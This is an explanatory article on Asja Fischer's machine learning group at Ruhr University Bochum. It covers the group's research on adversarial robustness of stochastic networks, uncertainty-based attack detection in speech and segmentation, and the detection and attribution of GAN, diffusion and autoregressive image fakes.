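# Asja Fischer's machine learning group at Ruhr University Bochum and its research on robustness

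## The group and its work with Bochum's security researchers

Asja Fischer is a computer scientist who has led the Chair for Machine Learning at Ruhr University Bochum since 2019. She works on deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that uses neural networks with many layers. These networks contain adjustable numbers, called weights, which are tuned on examples during training until the output fits. Her group studies why small, deliberate changes to their input make such networks fail, how networks can indicate that their outputs are uncertain, and how to tell machine-made images and speech from real ones. She does much of this work with computer security researchers.

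Fischer studied biology, bioinformatics, mathematics and cognitive science in Bochum, Lisbon and Osnabrück, according to Ruhr University Bochum's page *Prof. Dr. Asja Fischer*. She then worked on her doctorate in Bochum and Copenhagen, and defended it in Copenhagen in 2014. She was next a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, in the group of Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, and then held posts at the level of assistant professor in Bonn and Bochum. Besides holding her chair, she is a principal investigator in CASA, the university's cybersecurity cluster. The Lamarr Institute, an artificial intelligence research centre in Bochum's state of North Rhine-Westphalia, lists her as an associated principal investigator for trustworthy AI on its page *Prof. Dr. Asja Fischer*.

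Fischer's best-known early paper, *Difference Target Propagation*, is about how neural networks learn, not security. She published it in 2015 with Dong-Hyun Lee, Saizheng Zhang and Bengio, and in 2025 it won the Test of Time Award of the European machine learning conference ECML PKDD (Ahrens 2025, *Test of Time Award for Asja Fischer*). Networks still usually learn by backpropagation, which computes how much the error would change if each weight changed by an infinitesimal amount, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. *Difference Target Propagation* points out that relying on infinitesimal changes could become a serious problem as networks grow deeper and less linear. In the extreme case, the error changes only in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and doesn't indicate how to adjust the weights. Backpropagation is also an implausible account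 of how brains learn. The paper's alternative gives each layer a target, a value its output should have had, instead of a gradient.

That interest in how learning works still shapes the chair's research. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Chair for Machine Learning*, its members hold that theoretical understanding of deep networks lags behind what the networks can do, and that nobody can apply them in a trustworthy way without a better theory. They divide their research into the foundations of deep learning and the intersection of machine learning and security. Judging by the titles in the university's publication list for the chair, these two areas have mostly developed separately so far, with some papers on the mathematics of training and others on detecting fakes. The work on stochastic neural networks, which have randomness built in, connects them most clearly.

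Fischer's public statements tend to emphasise security. When she joined the Lamarr Institute's fellowship programme, which pays up to €600,000 over four years, she told the Horst Görtz Institute, in *Asja Fischer Becomes New Lamarr Fellow*, that photorealistic generated images can "spread disinformation or threaten highly skilled artistic professions". She named protecting image data from generative models as a research question. She also spoke about using artificial intelligence to improve IT security in a podcast episode that CASA summarises in *Podcasts on Cyber Security*.

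Fischer makes a longer argument in *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI* (Manduchi, Pandey et al., 2024). She and 25 others, including Sina Däubener from her chair, wrote the paper after a 2023 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer scientists. They ask whether the field is close to a perfect generative model, one that captures any distribution over real-world data and the causes behind it, and answer with "a resounding no". They grant that larger models and more data raise benchmark scores, but argue that scale does little about inefficiency or lack of transparency.

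Robustness is the part of their argument closest to the Bochum work. The 26 authors want a generative model to cope with data unlike its training data and also to withstand minor variations in its input. They attribute failures under minor variations largely to shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer well in the training data but that a small change can disrupt. Adapting a large model to a narrow task with the usual fine-tuning may also remove robustness that the original model had. One remedy they favour is to build human prior knowledge into the training. Because this is a position paper, its evidence comes from other people's experiments, and its forecast of a "distant vision" is the part most likely to be overtaken by later progress. The point about robustness does not depend on that forecast, since a model can improve on every benchmark and still fail when its input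 is deliberately changed by a small amount.

### The basic concepts

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. CISPA, a research centre for information security in Saarbrücken, gives the everyday example of a radio or television commercial that sounds harmless to the people in the room but issues commands to a voice assistant.

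Given a classifier f and an image x with correct label y, an attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y, while keeping the size of δ below a limit ε, such as a cap on how far any single pixel value may move. An attacker who knows the network can find δ with the methods used to train it, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the error.

A change too small to see can alter a model's output partly because many tiny shifts add up. Suppose a model multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1 and an attacker moves each by 1/255, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total shifts by about 590 times the average size of a weight, though no pixel has visibly changed. Real networks are not linear, but they often behave almost linearly close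 to a given input. Researchers measure resistance to such attacks by adversarial accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that a model still classifies correctly.

An uncertainty score is a number computed from a model's output that should be high when the prediction is likely to be wrong. For example, a photo-sorting app might assign one picture probabilities of 0.98 for "dog" and 0.01 each for "cat" and "fox", and another picture 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The app labels both "dog", but it should ask the user about the second. A simple score is one minus the highest probability, which gives 0.02 and 0.60. Another is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which uses all the probabilities and gives about 0.11 for the first picture and 1.08 for the second, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options. Neither score helps if the network assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, and an attacker may try to cause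 this.

The group's work on generated media covers three kinds of image generator. One is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The first turns random numbers into images, and the second tries to tell those images from real photographs. Each improves by exploiting the other's mistakes. GANs can produce portraits of people who do not exist, which are used as profile pictures for fake accounts. Even GAN images that look flawless can carry traces in their frequency spectrum, and *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) presents a detector based on these traces.

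A diffusion model learns to estimate the noise that its training procedure has added to photographs. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by text. Someone who types "a fox in a raincoat" into an image generator may well be using one.

Autoregressive image generators work more like a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. They treat a picture as a sequence of tokens, drawn from a fixed set of visual building blocks, and predict each token from the ones before it. The probability of the whole picture is the product p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. Unlike a GAN, such a model can therefore be used to calculate how likely it would be to produce a given sequence of tokens.

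### CASA and the partners in security

CASA is the main formal link between Fischer's chair and Bochum's security researchers, who routinely study attackers, fakes and defences. It is a Cluster of Excellence, a large research alliance that the German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main public research funder, supports under a joint federal and state programme. The acronym comes from its original name, "Cyber Security in the Age of Large-Scale Adversaries"; it is now called "CASA – Securing the Digital Society".

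CASA is based at the Horst Görtz Institute, the university's institute for IT security. According to Kremer (2025), the other participants are the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, also in Bochum, the Technical University of Berlin, and the universities of Bonn and Duisburg-Essen. CASA's first funding phase ran from 2019 to 2025. The second runs from 2026 to 2032 and brings €53 million, according to CASA. The Horst Görtz Institute's *Season's Greetings from Bochum Cybersecurity* (2025) gives €43 million, but Ruhr University Bochum's *Ceremonial launch of the new funding phase* (2026) also gives approximately €53 million, so the lower figure looks like a mistake.

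CASA's team page lists about 40 principal investigators. Most work on cryptography, hardware, software or the human side of security. Several work with machine learning, but only Fischer names deep learning itself as her main focus. Her work on generated media fits one of the cluster's current themes, defences against what CASA calls "AI-driven disinformation and societal polarization".

Most of the papers Fischer's group has written with Bochum's security researchers are about generated media. Thorsten Holz, who works on the security of computer systems, has co-written four papers with Fischer since 2024. They cover the detection of images from diffusion models, fake faces on Twitter, people's ability to recognise generated media, and labels on AI-made images. Lea Schönherr, a specialist in attacks on machine learning, co-wrote the last two and a further study on how well image detectors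 withstand attack. Jonas Ricker of Bochum is a co-author of all five papers.

The group's work with Erwin Quiring is mostly about watermarks, hidden signals that the operator of an image generator puts into its images to recognise them later. Three joint papers from 2025 deal with watermarks, and one of them presents a way to forge them. This follows the practice in security research of attacking a defence before relying on it. Quiring also took part in the Twitter study.

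Dorothea Kolossa is the group's partner for speech research. She has worked with Fischer and Matías Pizarro on detecting adversarial audio, such as a commercial that gives orders to a voice assistant, and on tracing synthetic speech to the system that made it.

Some of the security researchers who worked with the group have since left Ruhr University Bochum. Holz worked there from 2010 to 2021 and was co-spokesperson of CASA from 2019, according to the Max Planck Society's *Prof. Dr. Thorsten Holz*. He had moved to CISPA by the time he co-wrote the Twitter study, *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, with Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), and has since returned to Bochum as a scientific director of the Max Planck institute. Schönherr completed her doctorate in Bochum under Kolossa in 2021, partly funded by a CASA scholarship. She has been at CISPA since 2022 and leads a research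 group there. Kolossa is now at the Technical University of Berlin, in electronic systems for medical engineering, according to the DFG's entry *Professorin Dr.-Ing. Dorothea Kolossa*. CASA's *Erwin Quiring* lists Quiring at Bochum, in a research hub of the phase that ended in 2025. The joint work has continued despite the moves, as the study of attacks on image detectors first appeared two years after Schönherr joined CISPA, and CISPA's *Forschungsgruppe Schönherr* lists it among the conference papers of 2026.

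The collaboration also extends from machine learning into cryptography. Alexander May, who leads a cryptanalysis group at the university, published "Solving Concealed ILWE and Its Application for Breaking Masked Dilithium" with Fischer and seven others at ASIACRYPT 2025, a leading cryptography conference. Dilithium is a digital signature scheme meant to be secure even against quantum computers. A masked version splits its secret values into random pieces during computation, so that someone who measures, for example, the chip's power consumption learns nothing useful from any one piece.

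ILWE stands for "integer learning with errors", the problem of recovering whole numbers from many linear equations that are each slightly off. School algebra would be enough if the equations were exact. The errors make the problem resemble regression, the fitting of a line through scattered points, which is familiar work for a machine learning group.

That resemblance may be why Fischer's group took part, but an author list does not show who contributed which idea. The order of the names is little help, since cryptography papers customarily list authors alphabetically, and the nine names on this paper come very close to that. The lists do show which people work in both fields. Simon Damm is an author of the Dilithium paper and also of work on detecting images from diffusion models and autoregressive generators. Jonas Thietke, another of the nine, was first author in the same year of a paper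 with Fischer and Quiring on the correct use of cryptography in image watermarks. Damm and Thietke had also published a paper with May a few months earlier, on flawed randomness in digital signatures, which Fischer did not co-author.

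## How randomness and uncertainty can make a network more robust

An ordinary image classifier always gives the same output for the same image, so anyone with a copy of it can check in advance that an attack will work. An attacker can't be certain of this with a stochastic neural network, which averages its prediction over several random draws. In each draw, the network may sample its weights, switch off some of its neurons or add noise to the image. In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, Däubener and Fischer (2022) worked out why this randomness protects the network and by how much.

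### Attacking one draw and facing another

The attacker computes a change to the image using one set of random draws, and the network then classifies the altered image using a fresh set. Each set has its own decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible images where the two leading classes tie. The most direct route to the attacker's boundary is therefore usually in a slightly wrong direction for reaching the new one.

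For a linear classifier the effect has an exact form. The margin is the amount by which the correct class outscores a rival, and the gradient norm is how fast that margin shrinks when the image moves in the best direction for an attacker. If α is the angle between that best direction and the actual attack, the distance to the boundary along the attack is

distance = margin / (gradient norm × cos α)

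where the margin and the gradient come from the draws used for classification. The prediction survives if this distance is greater than the length of the attack for every rival class. At an angle of 90° or more, no attack in that direction can succeed, however long it is.

Suppose the margin is 2 and the gradient norm is 1. A perfectly aligned attack reaches the boundary at a distance of 2, so an attack of length 3 succeeds. If the attack is 60° off, cos α is 0.5 and the boundary is 4 away in that direction, so an attack of length 3 fails.

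Deep networks are not linear, but for those whose gradient changes at a limited rate L, Däubener and Fischer prove a weaker condition, which adds L/2 times the attack length to the denominator. In one of their test networks L could be as high as 20, which would shrink the guaranteed distance in the example from 4 to about 0.07. They checked both conditions on 100 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The share of images that the weaker condition could guarantee fell towards zero as the attacks grew. The linear formula predicted the real adversarial accuracy well for small attacks, so it is better read as an explanation of why small attacks fail than as a proof of safety.

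Däubener and Fischer conjecture that the angle grows with the variance of the gradient from draw to draw and shrinks as the average gradient gets longer. They have no proof for the general case, but they support the conjecture with a simulation. For each of many combinations of mean and variance, they drew 10,000 pairs of random vectors with 1,000 dimensions, and the angles behaved as expected.

They also attacked six trained networks, four on FashionMNIST and two on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A Bayesian network and an "infinite mixture" both draw their weights at random but have different training objectives. Two others add noise to the image, and the last two use dropout, which switches off neurons at random. Each attack took a single step along a gradient averaged over 100 random draws.

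| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images, 100 draws | Adversarial accuracy, 1 draw at inference | Adversarial accuracy, 100 draws at inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network (FashionMNIST) | 85.21% | 35.76% | 36.50% |
| Infinite mixture (FashionMNIST) | 85.72% | 44.67% | 47.96% |
| Input noise, variance 0.05 (FashionMNIST) | 88.63% | 36.15% | 35.91% |
| Input noise, variance 0.1 (FashionMNIST) | 88.27% | 40.63% | 39.67% |
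| Dropout 0.3 (CIFAR10) | 92.74% | 42.64% | 42.82% |
| Dropout 0.6 (CIFAR10) | 93.69% | 47.18% | 47.02% |

In each pair, the network with more variable predictions withstood more attacks. The Bayesian network and the infinite mixture are the best comparison because they share an architecture and do almost equally well on unaltered images. The infinite mixture's gradient varied about three times as much as the Bayesian network's, and it classified 11 percentage points more of the attacked images correctly. The dropout pair is weaker evidence about the angle because the network with more dropout also had an average gradient about 16% shorter, which lengthens the distance to the boundary at any angle.

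The last two columns are nearly the same. Averaging more draws at inference makes the network more predictable and reduces the angle, which would by itself help the attacker, but it also shortens the gradient because random parts that point in different directions cancel out. On average, the product of gradient norm and cos α stays the same. The infinite mixture gained about three points, but its accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 79.15% to 85.72%. The number of draws at inference therefore mostly affects accuracy and the amount of computation.

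The standard objection to random defences, which Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner raised in 2018, before this work, is that many of them only obscure the gradient, and attackers can recover it by averaging over many draws. Däubener and Fischer's experiments support this, since adversarial accuracy fell when the attacker used more draws or a stronger attack with 100 steps. They reply that even if unlimited averaging gave the attacker the exact average gradient, the network would still classify with a fresh random draw, so the angle would stay above zero.

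That is true of the angle, but the benefit is limited, as the calculation about inference draws shows. Suppose the average gradient has length 1, and a single draw's gradient has length 2 and lies at 60° to it. The single draw's length times the cosine of the angle is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as the attacker would face if the network had no randomness and used the average. An attacker who can take enough draws is in effect attacking the averaged network, so randomness then helps only if it has given that network wider margins or gentler gradients.

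This makes training important, and Däubener, Damm and Fischer (2025), in *ELBO, regularized maximum likelihood, and their common one-sample approximation*, revisit the two objectives that separate a Bayesian network from an infinite mixture. The usual Bayesian objective, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), averages the logarithm of the probability that each draw of the weights gives to the correct answer, while the alternative takes the logarithm of the average probability. Both add a term that keeps the distribution of the weights from straying too far from the prior.

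Swapping the two operations matters when the draws disagree. If one draw gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average of the logarithms is −1.20, while the logarithm of the average is −0.69. If both draws give 0.5, both results are −0.69. The ELBO therefore penalises disagreement between draws, while the alternative allows it as long as the average probability is high. With a single draw per training step, a common shortcut, the two objectives are identical, which may explain why earlier studies of them reached contradictory results. Däubener, Damm and Fischer argue, and find in experiments, that the alternative increases the variance of predictions, improves adversarial robustness and makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect.

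### Guarantees for a classifier that can be uncertain

Experiments with known attacks can't rule out a better attack later. Randomized smoothing, in the form that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, gives a guarantee instead. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most frequent answer. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, which limits how much the share of copies in each class can change.

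If p_A is the probability of the most frequent class, p_B that of the runner-up and σ the standard deviation of the noise, the answer can't change within the certified radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. The radius measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 of these values. If they range from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.4 allows an attacker to change each one by about 0.007, or roughly two steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file.

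Many practical systems also refuse to answer when an uncertainty score is too high, and the original guarantee takes no account of this. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, treat "uncertain" as one more class. Each noisy copy now gets either a confident label or the label "uncertain", depending on whether its score exceeds a threshold. From the new probabilities they derive two radii:

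- R_CC, within which the smoothed classifier gives the same answer and remains confident. Here "uncertain" counts as a rival class.
- R_NCL, within which it never switches to a confident wrong answer, provided that the original answer was right. Here the probability of "uncertain" is added to that of the predicted class.

With σ = 0.25 and three classes with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the ordinary radius R is about 0.171. If the threshold marks some copies as uncertain, the probabilities might become 0.65, 0.10 and 0.05 for the classes and 0.20 for "uncertain". R_CC, computed from 0.65 and 0.20, is then about 0.153, and R_NCL, computed from 0.85 and 0.10, is about 0.290.

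Which radius matters depends on the attacker's goal. A car that confidently misreads a stop sign may crash, so R_NCL matters if the attacker wants to cause a crash. If making the car hesitate at every junction is enough for the attacker, only R_CC offers protection. A classifier that is always uncertain would be useless but have the largest possible R_NCL, so R_NCL means little on its own.

R_CC can exceed R, although it guarantees more. This happens when most of the uncertain copies would otherwise have been classified as the runner-up. If the probabilities in the example became 0.68, 0.10 and 0.10, with 0.12 uncertain, R_CC would be about 0.205. In the experiments, R_CC exceeded R for only 0.6% to 8.2% of correctly classified images, depending on the model. These cases suggest that a good uncertainty score should stay low around the correct class and rise quickly on the other side of the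 boundary.

R_NCL was up to 20.93% larger than R, the best average gain per image across all the models and scores tested. This gain came from a CIFAR10 system that first removes noise with a diffusion model and then applies a classifier trained to lose confidence in the direction of adversarial examples. The score was the gap between the two highest class probabilities. For the same system and score, R_CC was 11.75% smaller than R. At the low end, one ImageNet model's R_NCL was only 0.21% larger than R, with entropy as the score.

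Certified accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly with a radius above a given size, changes much less. SmoothAdv, a model trained on noisy adversarial examples, reached 60.22% on CIFAR10 at a radius of 0.4 under the ordinary guarantee and 60.89% under R_NCL, with entropy as the score. The test used about 900 images, so the difference is about six images. An image whose radius grows by 20%, from 0.10 to 0.12, still doesn't count at 0.4. Requiring confidence can have a larger effect. For a version of the diffusion-based system with slightly less noise, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.8 fell from 23.67% under R to 14.00% under R_CC.

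The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. For each image, Däubener and colleagues classify 1,000 noisy copies to identify the leading classes and another 100,000 (10,000 for their largest model) to estimate their probabilities. Even then the guarantee is statistical, with an error rate of at most 0.1%. Some of this computation goes into estimating the runner-up's probability separately, whereas the original method assigns all the probability outside the top class to a single other class. In the three-class example, that assumption would reduce R from 0.171 to 0.131. In their tests, the separate estimate helped only slightly, because they could identify a runner-up with statistical confidence in only about 30% of cases.

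### Using uncertainty to spot an attack

Running more than 100,000 classifications per input would be far too slow for a voice assistant. An approach that needs less computation is to keep the model unchanged and check its output for signs of an attack. At each short time step, most modern speech recognisers produce a probability for every token in their vocabulary, such as a letter or part of a word. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) compute six numbers from these probabilities: the median, the minimum, the maximum, the entropy, and two measures of how much the distribution changes by the next time step. Speech normally changes gradually, but noise added by an attacker may make the predictions jump.

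They summarise each number over the whole recording by its mean, median, minimum and maximum, which gives 24 scores. The simplest detector fits a bell curve to one score on ordinary recordings and flags any recording whose score is improbable under that curve, so it needs no examples of attacks. Other versions combine the votes of several such detectors or feed all the scores into a small neural network. The check adds about 20 milliseconds per recording on a graphics processor.

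Pizarro and colleagues were surprised that the score that worked best was the median token probability averaged over time. A plausible reason is that a confident recogniser gives almost every token a probability near zero, so spreading even a little probability across the vocabulary raises the median. Average entropy, the more obvious measure of uncertainty, did about as well.

They tested the detectors on seven recognisers covering English, German, Italian and Mandarin. They had trained these recognisers with background noise and other distortions, which is a common way to prepare them for real recordings. Attacks designed to make the recognisers output a chosen sentence still succeeded almost every time. It would take a comparison with recognisers trained only on clean speech to tell whether the noisy training made the attacks harder. The simplest detector separated attacked recordings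 from clean speech with an average AUROC of 99%, and from noisy speech with 97%. An earlier method that looks for inconsistencies over time reached 95% and 93%.

Attacks that only garble the transcript were harder to detect. The AUROC fell to 87% for one of them and to 60%, not far from guessing, for another that changes few words. With a threshold that aimed to catch at least half of these attacks, the simplest detector wrongly flagged 49% of ordinary recordings on average, which would make it unusable against them. These attacks are less dangerous than a hidden command, and people can usually hear the noise.

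An attacker who knows that a detector protects a speech recogniser can try to fool both at once. Pizarro and colleagues simulated this by adding a penalty to the attack that pushes the detector's score towards its normal value. The simplest detector's accuracy dropped to 45%, which is worse than chance, and the best version reached only about 60%. However, the attacks became much louder. The speech was only 5 to 18 decibels louder than the added noise, down from 31 to 54.

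That noise allows a second check, in which Pizarro and colleagues filter the recording, transcribe it again and compare the two transcripts. The transcripts differ much more for an attacked recording than for an ordinary one. This check brought accuracy back to about 92% for attacks on the simplest detector and about 97% for attacks on the neural network. The recovery is encouraging but less secure than it looks, because the researchers optimised the attacks against DistriBlock's scores and not against the filter. They note that earlier defences that modify the input became less effective once attackers accounted for them.

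The same idea works for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. This task matters for automated driving, where an attack might remove the pedestrians from the network's output. In *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, Maag and Fischer (2023) compute the entropy and two other uncertainty scores for each pixel and average them over the image. They also compute the average probability of each class. A simple classifier then uses these few averages to decide whether the image has been attacked. One version of the classifier is trained only on clean images, while another is also trained on examples of a single weak attack and then tested on different ones.

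At the best threshold, the detectors' accuracy reached 100% for some combinations of attack and network. It was 96.89% for an attack that removes pedestrians, even though the network mislabelled only about 15% of the pixels under that attack. The detectors did worse against a strong attack that makes the network assign a few wrong classes to large areas, because the network is often confident in those labels. High uncertainty is therefore an unreliable sign of an attack, and unusually low average uncertainty can be a better one in such cases.

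Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, repeated the test with more attacks and five networks, two of them transformers, a newer type of architecture. The average detection accuracy was 89.36%. Transformers often resisted the attacks better, but attacks on them were harder to detect because the attacks changed the output less. Both segmentation studies report the accuracy at whichever of 40 thresholds worked best for the test images. An operator has to choose a threshold before an attack, so accuracy in practice would probably be lower.

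Both studies also assume that the attacker doesn't know the detector, even with full access to the segmentation network, so they don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who does. The speech results give reason for caution, because the segmentation detectors rely on similar averages and an attacker could add a penalty for unusual values in the same way. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether that would make the changes to an image as noticeable as the noise in the speech recordings.

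## Recognising machine-made images and tracing their source

A detector of machine-made images is itself a classifier. It computes a score from an image and labels the image fake if the score passes a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in which trace left by the generator they rely on, and Fischer's group has looked for a new trace with each new kind of generator.

### The grid that GANs leave behind

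GANs leave their trace in the frequency spectrum. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Joel Frank, Fischer and four colleagues convert each image with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform rewrites the pixel values as a sum of cosine waves running across and down the image. For a greyscale image I of N₁ by N₂ pixels, the strength of the wave with frequencies k₁ and k₂ is, up to a constant,

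D(k₁, k₂) = Σₓ Σᵧ I(x, y) · cos[π(x + ½)k₁ / N₁] · cos[π(y + ½)k₂ / N₂].

Smooth areas of an image, such as a clear sky, need only low frequencies, while edges and fine texture need high ones. In photographs, the strength of each frequency falls steadily as the frequency rises. GAN images have too much strength at high frequencies, and the excess often forms a regular grid.

The difference is large enough for a very simple detector to find. Frank and colleagues tested a linear classifier on 10,000 images, half of them photographs of faces and half generated by StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic portraits. The classifier was right 75.78% of the time using pixel values and 100% of the time using frequencies.

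Frank and colleagues attribute the grid to upsampling. A GAN starts from a short list of numbers and enlarges it in steps, usually doubling the resolution each time, so it has to fill in the missing pixels. If it copies the nearest pixel, a weaker mirror image of the low frequencies appears among the high ones, and each later doubling mirrors the result again. To test this explanation, they trained three versions of StyleGAN on photographs of bedrooms. The linear classifier's accuracy on frequencies was 98.24% for the version that copied the nearest pixel, 85.96% for one that also smoothed the copies with a small filter (bilinear), and 84.20% for one that smoothed them with a larger filter (binomial). Better smoothing therefore weakens the trace, but a small non-linear network still recognised the images from all three versions perfectly.

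The spectrum also differs between GANs, which makes attribution possible. A network with about 170,000 weights was 99.64% accurate at identifying whether a bedroom image was real and, if not, which of four GANs had made it. An earlier network with about 9 million weights reached 98.33% using the pixels.

The method did much worse on compressed or cropped images, which are common on the internet. Frank and colleagues altered about half of the bedroom images and measured the small network's accuracy, first after training on clean images and then after training on altered ones.

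| Alteration | Accuracy after training on clean images | Accuracy after training on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 61.42% | 93.61% |
| Cropping | 83.52% | 98.83% |
| JPEG compression | 71.86% | 94.83% |
| Noise | 48.99% | 89.56% |

If the network still classified the unaltered half of the images as accurately as before, it must have misclassified almost every noisy one. Training on altered images restored most of the lost accuracy, but whoever trains the network has to know which alterations to expect.

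Frank and colleagues predicted in 2020 that their method would stay usable, because GANs have to expand a compact code into a large image. They had tried to remove the grid during training, by penalising unnatural spectra and by adding a second critic that used only frequencies. Each attempt either had no effect or made the training collapse. The prediction was reasonable for GANs, but diffusion models soon replaced them as the leading image generators.

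### What carried over to diffusion models

The closest test of the prediction is in an appendix to *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, by Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022). They fitted simple classifiers to small greyscale crops of images from five GANs and five diffusion models, all trained on the same bedroom photographs. With the best frequency representation for each generator, accuracy averaged 90.9% on the GANs but only 63.1% on the diffusion models, compared with 50% for guessing.

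Four of the five diffusion models left almost no visible grid. The exception was a latent diffusion model, which removes noise from a compact code and then expands the code into an image with a decoder. The simple classifier reached 73.0% on its images, the highest of the five. So the 2020 argument about expanding a compact code still partly holds for generators that work this way, but the method based on it did not remain generally usable. Upsampling alone can't explain the grid, since the denoising networks in the other diffusion models also contain upsampling layers.

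Diffusion models had a fainter flaw: their images were too weak at the highest frequencies. Ricker and colleagues suspect this comes from the training objective, which gives every denoising step roughly equal weight, although the last few steps add the fine detail and are the hardest to get right.

Larger detectors built for GANs also did poorly on diffusion images. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of real images, the best of them caught 99.7% of the GAN images but only 25.7% of the diffusion images. Retraining on diffusion images made detection nearly perfect, so those images do contain usable traces. Training on diffusion images also helped detect GAN images more than the reverse. A detector trained on all five diffusion models caught 94.26% of the GAN images at the same false alarm rate, while one trained on all five GANs caught only 26.34% of the diffusion images. A plausible reason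 is that a detector trained on GAN images learns only their conspicuous flaws, whereas one trained on diffusion images has to learn subtler flaws that both kinds of generator share.

Research from outside Bochum supports this explanation. In *Frequency Bias Matters*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on images from one GAN and tested them on images from another GAN and on altered images. When they removed the high frequencies, accuracy on images from the first GAN fell, but for two of the four networks accuracy on the unfamiliar images rose markedly. High frequencies are easy to learn from, but they also change the most between generators.

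Retraining a detector for every new generator takes many example images. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, found a way to avoid it for latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. These models rely on an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder E compresses an image into a compact code, and the decoder D turns a code back into an image. AEROBLADE passes the suspect image x through both and measures how much it has changed:

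error(x) = d(x, D(E(x))).

The distance d compares the two images in the inner layers of an image recognition network, which matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels does. A generated image came out of a decoder, so the same decoder can reproduce it closely. A photograph usually has no close match among the images the decoder can make, so the reconstruction loses fine detail.

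An investigator rarely knows which generator to suspect, so AEROBLADE tries several autoencoders and keeps the smallest error. If three autoencoders gave errors of 0.012, 0.004 and 0.015, the score would be 0.004, and the second autoencoder would indicate the likely source. The procedure requires a threshold but no training.

Ricker and colleagues tested AEROBLADE on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 images from each of seven generators released in 2022 and 2023. Its mean average precision was 0.992. With equal numbers of real and generated images, guessing would score about 0.5 on this measure and a perfect detector would score 1. At a threshold that flags 5% of real images, AEROBLADE detected between 96.3% and 99.9% of the generated images, depending on the generator. A conventional detector trained on 400,000 images did slightly better.

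AEROBLADE's performance depends heavily on which autoencoder it uses. On images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, average precision was 0.991 with the matching autoencoder, 0.722 with the one from Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.552 with the one from Kandinsky, another generator. Midjourney's autoencoder is secret, but AEROBLADE detected Midjourney images almost perfectly using the one from Stable Diffusion 2, presumably because the two are similar. This may not work for the next closed generator. AEROBLADE also can't tell images from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 apart, because the two models share an autoencoder.

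It also works less well on simple pictures such as logos. Any autoencoder reproduces a plain area accurately, whether or not a machine made it, so the error is little help in telling real pictures from generated ones. Ricker and colleagues consider this acceptable because a fake logo is less harmful than a fake photograph. In photographs, the error's dependence on detail is even useful, because a map of the error can help locate the part of a real picture that somebody has replaced with generated content.

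### Reading the probabilities of autoregressive generators

*PRADA* (Damm, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an autoregressive generator made a picture from how much the prompt changes the probabilities the generator assigns. The picture's probability alone is a poor guide, because a plain picture may be probable under many models, whoever made it.

PRADA first converts the image into tokens with the generator's own tokenizer. It then runs the generator as if to produce this image, but inserts the image's actual tokens instead of drawing new ones, and records the probability of each token with the prompt and without it. The original prompt is usually unknown, so a captioning model writes a substitute. Class-to-image models take a category such as "goldfish" instead of a prompt, and PRADA uses the category in the same way. For each token, the quantity of interest is

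Δ = log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens) − log p(token | earlier tokens).

If the prompt raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02, Δ = log 0.02 − log 0.01 = 0.69. If it lowers the probability from 0.02 to 0.01, Δ is −0.69, and if it makes no difference, Δ is 0.

Using Δ directly gave an average AUROC of only 77.1% on class-to-image models and 70.4% on text-to-image models, because the pattern that marks a generated image varies from model to model. PRADA therefore learns a scoring function for each generator, in three parts:

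- A single number, α, sets the balance between the two probabilities. The function uses (2 − α) times the first logarithm minus α times the second, which equals Δ when α is 1.
- A tiny neural network with 321 parameters turns the result for each token into a score. It has one input, two layers of 16 units and one output.
- Some generators build a picture in stages from coarse to fine. For these, PRADA averages the token scores within each stage and learns how much weight each stage deserves.

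This calibration needs only 250 real and 250 generated images per generator. To trace an image, PRADA computes its score under every candidate model and chooses the model with the highest score. If no score is above zero, it treats the image as real or as made by an unknown model.

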